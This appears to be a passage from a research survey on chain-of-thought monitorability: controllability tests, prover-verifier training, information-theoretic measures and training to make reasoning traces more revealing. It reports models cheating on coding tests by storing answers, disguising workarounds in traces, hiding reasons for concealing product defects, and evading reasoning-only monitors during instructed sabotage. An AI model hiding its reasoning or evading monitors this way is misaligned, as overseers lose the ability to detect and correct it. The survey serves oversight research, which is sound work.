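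It makes sense that lower perplexity goes with more ability to reason without writing out steps, because people often leave the working out of what they write. A web page might state that 73 × 27 = 1,971 without showing any steps, and a model can predict the 1,971 reliably only if it remembers the product or can multiply within a single forward pass. To get better at predicting such text, a model has to work out more before it writes.

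draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered evidence in December that perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post concludes that better perplexity makes models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. It asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI already has.

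Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) repeats some of the post's figures. Barlark is a satirical site written by a language model, so the figures may be unreliable. On one benchmark, Astra reportedly scored about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to earlier models, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above on another. OpenAI had included Astra when fitting its own line, which pulled the line towards Astra and made the model look normal.

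If those figures are right, they are the best evidence so far that better prediction alone doesn't explain Astra. They don't show that looping made the difference, because contaminated test problems would also put a model above the line.

Silent ability and poor monitorability are correlated, but the evidence that one leads to the other is weaker. A model that can solve a 30-minute problem without writing may still write out its solution from habit. A model can leave out of its trace only as much reasoning as it can do silently, and how much it does leave out depends on its habits. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but still expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

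### Translating internal activity into text

If more of the reasoning happens internally, overseers will need a way to read it there. One method is to record a model's activity at some layer and have another model describe it in ordinary language. The description looks like a chain of thought, but the model under study didn't write it.

Faithfulness is harder to test in a translation of a model's activity than in written reasoning. An experimenter can delete a written step and see whether the answer changes, but deleting a sentence of the translation has no effect because the model never read it. The experimenter has to alter the activity itself, as Li and colleagues did when they suppressed a direction linked to finding security flaws, and then check whether the behaviour changes as the translation implies.

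A translator can also guess a plausible step instead of reading it from the model's activity. Suppose a model is working on the contact lens problem and the translator produces "dividing the cost by the number of pairs". A sensible solver would do that at that point, so the translator might produce the sentence even if the model were dividing by the number of single lenses. Problems with only one route to the answer would be a useful check. On a Collatz problem, for example, a good translator should find each number in the right order. But a capable translator could recognise the problem and work out the sequence itself, so a correct sequence would not prove that it had read the numbers from the activity.

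Pachocki hopes to combine reading chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. According to Barlark, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has also pointed to such monitors. Developers could train one on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour to give a single warning score instead of text. This avoids the problem of translation, but the overseer wouldn't know what triggered the warning.

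## Training and instructing models to reason readably

An overseer can ask a model to reason readably or train it to do so. In earlier experiments, researchers asked models such as GPT-4o to reason in shorthand. The models did, but they wrote that reasoning in their visible answers. Reasoning models have a separate thinking channel, and until recently they mostly failed to follow instructions about what they wrote there.

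### Asking for a particular form

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its roughly 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

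The 13 reasoning models in the test scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) point out in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that the models readily follow such instructions in their final answers, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures. Models often wrote in a trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. *ReasonIF* (2025) found similar results for instructions about language, format and length. Every open model it tested followed the instructions in fewer than a quarter of its traces, and did so less often on harder problems.

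Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. One small OLMo model's control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase letters probably can't disguise a plan in it either. But OpenAI's later lifecycle study found that reinforcement learning can also increase control.

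GPT-6 Astra scores far higher. Short traces are easier to control, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Traces that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem, and it did so from the first word. In another, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. The two older models named William Clark in their reasoning anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

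The physics trace looks bizarre, but a monitor can follow the whole calculation in it. The trace about the desk is in plain English but contains nothing about how Astra reached the answer, so an overseer who checked only for readable English would wrongly prefer it.

Astra could probably recall Clark's name without any written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires that reasoning. But when OpenAI told the models to carry out sabotage secretly, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only the chain of thought. A specialised monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly every attempt.

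### Why models ignored the instructions

Van Deventer and colleagues traced much of the failure to the first word of the reasoning. Without any instruction about form, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 99.89% probability of starting with "Okay". An instruction lowered that only to 99.40%. It made openings that complied more likely, but their combined probability stayed below 0.25%.

To test this explanation, they blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token and let the model write freely after that. They also added an example of an obedient trace to the prompt.

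| Model | Instruction only | Usual openings blocked | Openings blocked and example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8% | 25.4% | 49.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2.9% | 22.5% | 37.4% |

These models could control their reasoning better than their scores suggested, but they rarely started to do so. Their low controllability was therefore weaker protection than it seemed in March, because it came partly from a habit that can be stopped by blocking a single word.

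### Control as a help and a risk

If a model obeyed every instruction about its reasoning, an overseer could choose the medium, such as English with numbered steps and stated assumptions. But the trace would then be weaker evidence of what the model would have written unprompted. For instance, when Astra numbers its steps on request, the overseer learns mainly that it can do so. If a model can hardly avoid starting with "Okay", nobody has chosen its wording, and a confession in its trace was probably not written to impress an overseer.

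A model's ability to leave things out of its reasoning may be more worrying than other kinds of control. Van Deventer and colleagues separated instructions to add something (such as a number before each sentence), to change the style (such as writing in Spanish) and to leave something out (such as a particular word). Across twelve models, those that were better at adding or restyling tended to be easier to monitor, while those that were better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor. Twelve models are too few to settle this, but the pattern makes sense, because translating a trace into Spanish need not remove any information, whereas omissions may remove a fact the monitor needs. Astra improved on all eight types of instruction in CoT-Control, including instructions to avoid keywords.

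Traces can also lose information when nobody has asked for a particular form. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra's traces often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol's more openly described bypassing a constraint. When a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, its traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. OpenAI doesn't think the wording on the coding tasks was necessarily deliberate, but it is less informative for a monitor either way.

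### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train for readability, as they do when they reward a model for reasoning in one language. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train for more than language choice, using a weaker model as the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose, but the model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

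The researchers then set up a game between this large model (the prover) and a much smaller one (the verifier). Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

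The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting anything that merely looks like good mathematics. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size worked well, but training was unstable with one ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

By the end of training, the contractors judged the helpful solutions as reliably as they had judged the original model's, and the prover had become substantially more accurate. But it was less accurate than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

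One proposed way to avoid the tax is to let the model reason without restriction and then write a separate proof for the reader. This would work well for checking mathematics, but it wouldn't help a monitor much, because the readable text would no longer be the reasoning. The game itself has a milder version of this problem, because it rewards solutions that a reader can check, regardless of how the model found them.

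### Measuring what a trace gives away

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, set style aside and ask how much a trace reveals about the output. Their measure is mutual information:

mutual information = (uncertainty about the output before reading the trace) − (uncertainty after reading it)

The monitor knows the prompt in both cases. Suppose an agent has to repair a function, and half the time it stores the test answers instead. Before reading the trace, a monitor faces an even choice between two outcomes, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the trace is right about the agent's method 90% of the time, the uncertainty left over is:

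−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

So the trace supplies about 0.53 bits. The table compares it with other possible traces.

| What the trace says | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| The agent's true method, every time | 1 bit |
| The agent's true method, 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| "I'll write a general solution", every time | 0 bits |
| "hh3" before storing answers and "q24" before a real repair | 1 bit |

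The third trace is readable but useless to a monitor, whereas a monitor that learned the code in the unreadable fourth trace could catch every case.

Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information between trace and output is necessary for a trace to help a monitor, but not sufficient. A trace might reveal only what the agent will call its variables. What matters is the information about the property the monitor is looking for, and this limits how much reading the trace can help:

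gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information about the property)

If a trace contains 0.02 nats of information (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) about whether the agent cheated, even an ideal monitor that reads the trace can outperform one that sees only the prompt by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Real monitors do worse than the ideal for two reasons. A monitor may misread what the trace implies about the output, as an outsider would with "hh3", or it may correctly predict what the agent will do but misjudge whether that counts as cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the bigger problem with current models. A model that monitors itself can still misjudge whether its behaviour counts as cheating, even though it can't misread its own code.

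The theory covers only properties that someone could determine from the prompt and the output, which usually excludes whether a hint caused an answer. If the hint is that a professor favours an option, a one-sided argument for that option predicts the answer very well, so its mutual information with the answer is high even if it never mentions the professor.

### Training traces to predict the output

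The same paper used mutual information as an extra reward during reinforcement learning to keep traces from becoming less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) instead made mutual information the goal of a separate training stage, to see whether that stage could repair models whose traces had already degraded.

For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace is:

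reward = [ln(probability of the output given its own trace) − ln(average probability of that output across all the traces)] / (length of the output)

Suppose there are two traces and the output is one token long. If the first trace's output has probability 0.8 given that trace and 0.2 given the second, the average is 0.5, and the first trace's reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.47. If the probability is 0.8 given either trace, the reward is 0, because the first trace is no more informative about the output than the second.

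Two additions guard against side effects. The reward stops rising for the most informative quarter of traces, so training concentrates on the rest. The second addition penalizes the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given trace, because it could otherwise earn the reward by giving "hh3" a private meaning. The method needs neither labelled examples of misconduct nor a monitor that the model could learn to fool.

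The researchers tested it on three models with degraded reasoning:

| Model | Cause of the damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reward for short reasoning | Coverage and legibility (0 to 4) | 3.28 | 3.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward for passing visible tests and evading a monitor | Cheating programs caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Documents about concealing product defects and about monitoring | Denials of defects caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

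In the first case, another model scored each trace for legibility and coverage (whether it contained the necessary reasoning). Training recovered 56% of the loss from compression on graduate science questions, although that loss was small. Scores from two other judges showed similar gains. On a multiple-choice question about neural networks, the model dismissed most of the options with "many are false" in the compressed trace, while in the repaired trace it checked each option in turn.

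The Qwen model wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but often failed a hidden one. After repair, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating programs, but it wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the others. The monitor's score on OpenAI's measure rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. The model's cheating rate also fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of its programs that were correct rose from 11% to 49%.

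The third model answered customers' questions about products with known defects. After reading about monitoring, it had learned to hide its reasons for concealing the defects, without seeing any examples of hidden reasoning. Repair cut its outright denials from 56% to 25% and raised honest disclosure from 17% to 75%, still below the 99% rate before any of this training.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two routes to such gains. In revelation, the model behaves as before but discloses in its trace what it is doing. In replacement, its behaviour changes along with the trace. Much of the Qwen result was replacement, since the model mostly wrote traces that led it to honest programs. The drop in cheating is welcome, but it is not evidence that the model became more candid. The rise in the share of remaining cheating that the monitor caught is better evidence of candour.

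### What the training costs

The method had little effect on accuracy in GPT-OSS-120B:

| Version | Graduate science | Exam questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, after monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Compressed | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, then repaired | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

These results show no sign of the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found. However, their prover had to become more accurate while staying readable, whereas GPT-OSS was already a capable reasoner. Without the penalty, the repaired model's accuracy on the science questions fell to 27%, and its traces averaged 1,931 tokens instead of 515.

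How much longer the traces became depended on the task. On the science questions, the median trace grew from 230 to 311 tokens, still less than half the original 681. The Qwen model's traces grew from 53 tokens to 237 on average, while the customer-service model's stayed at about 122. To check whether length alone explained the gains, the researchers trained other versions just to write more. This helped the compressed model about as much as the new objective had, but hardly helped the other two. A Qwen model that wrote 233 tokens without the new objective had only 3.9% of its cheating caught.

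The method also helped a model that had not been deliberately damaged. A 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model responded to harmful requests, and a monitor read part of each trace to predict whether the answer would be safe. On one benchmark, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 64% to 75%, and the traces became shorter. Balanced accuracy rose by about 5 points on two other benchmarks.

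The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. After training, cutting the trace changed the outcome more in the coding and customer-service models, and their outputs matched the traces better. Before training, the Qwen model had often described a general solution and then written a program that stored the test answers. It did this less often afterward. In the harmful-request tests, the traces had no more influence on the answers than before training, although fewer traces contained a harmful plan that the model didn't carry out.

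Nobody yet knows whether these gains would survive further reinforcement learning, or how well the method works for agents that act over many steps. The method also doesn't remove a model's ability to hide its reasoning on request. After adjusting for length, compression had roughly doubled GPT-OSS's controllability, from 3.2% to 6.1%, and the repair left it at 6% to 7%. Anwar and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which usually writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

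*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) addresses the problem of hints more directly. It builds pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, then trains models on them in three ways, one of which rewards reasoning traces that help a monitor. Monitorability generally improved, but the amount depended on the method, the model and the monitor, and two scoring methods sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning also sometimes raises monitorability, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) attributes to models adopting narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gain was negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce the gain even while performance improved.

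### Side effects of rewarding harmless-looking text

Rewarding a model for harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to write such reasoning without changing what it does. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this in 2025 and proposed judging only the outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that this precaution isn't enough. A model trained to produce harmless-looking outputs can start to write harmless-looking reasoning too, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. And because the reasoning comes first, harmless-looking reasoning can make a harmless-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both.

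The paper tests a remedy for each problem. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that habits from one don't spread to the other. The other removes the part of the training update that credits reasoning for leading to a safe-looking output. Compared with ordinary training, the remedies gave a better overall combination of monitorability and task performance. But in an experiment with hints, each one kept the model's use of the hint visible while lowering its task reward, and using both reduced the reward to almost nothing.

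### Industry recommendations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability in January 2026. It recommends that developers:

- develop standard tests of monitorability and publish the results
- avoid training chains of thought to "look nice"
- prefer architectures that have to write out long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal activity
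- give up small gains in capability when they would make reasoning much harder to read

The Forum adds that other considerations can override these norms. It also declines to recommend publishing models' raw reasoning, because public scrutiny would give developers a reason to clean it up.

Developers only partly follow the first recommendation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes reporting four things: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much access to the chain of thought improves that detection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

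The second recommendation conflicts with the most promising training result. The Forum recommends that developers, where appropriate, train the chain of thought only to produce better outputs and actions, and OpenAI has committed not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. Training for mutual information puts direct pressure on the reasoning, although it rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the output, not for how it looks. A developer would need an exception to either rule, as written, to use this training.
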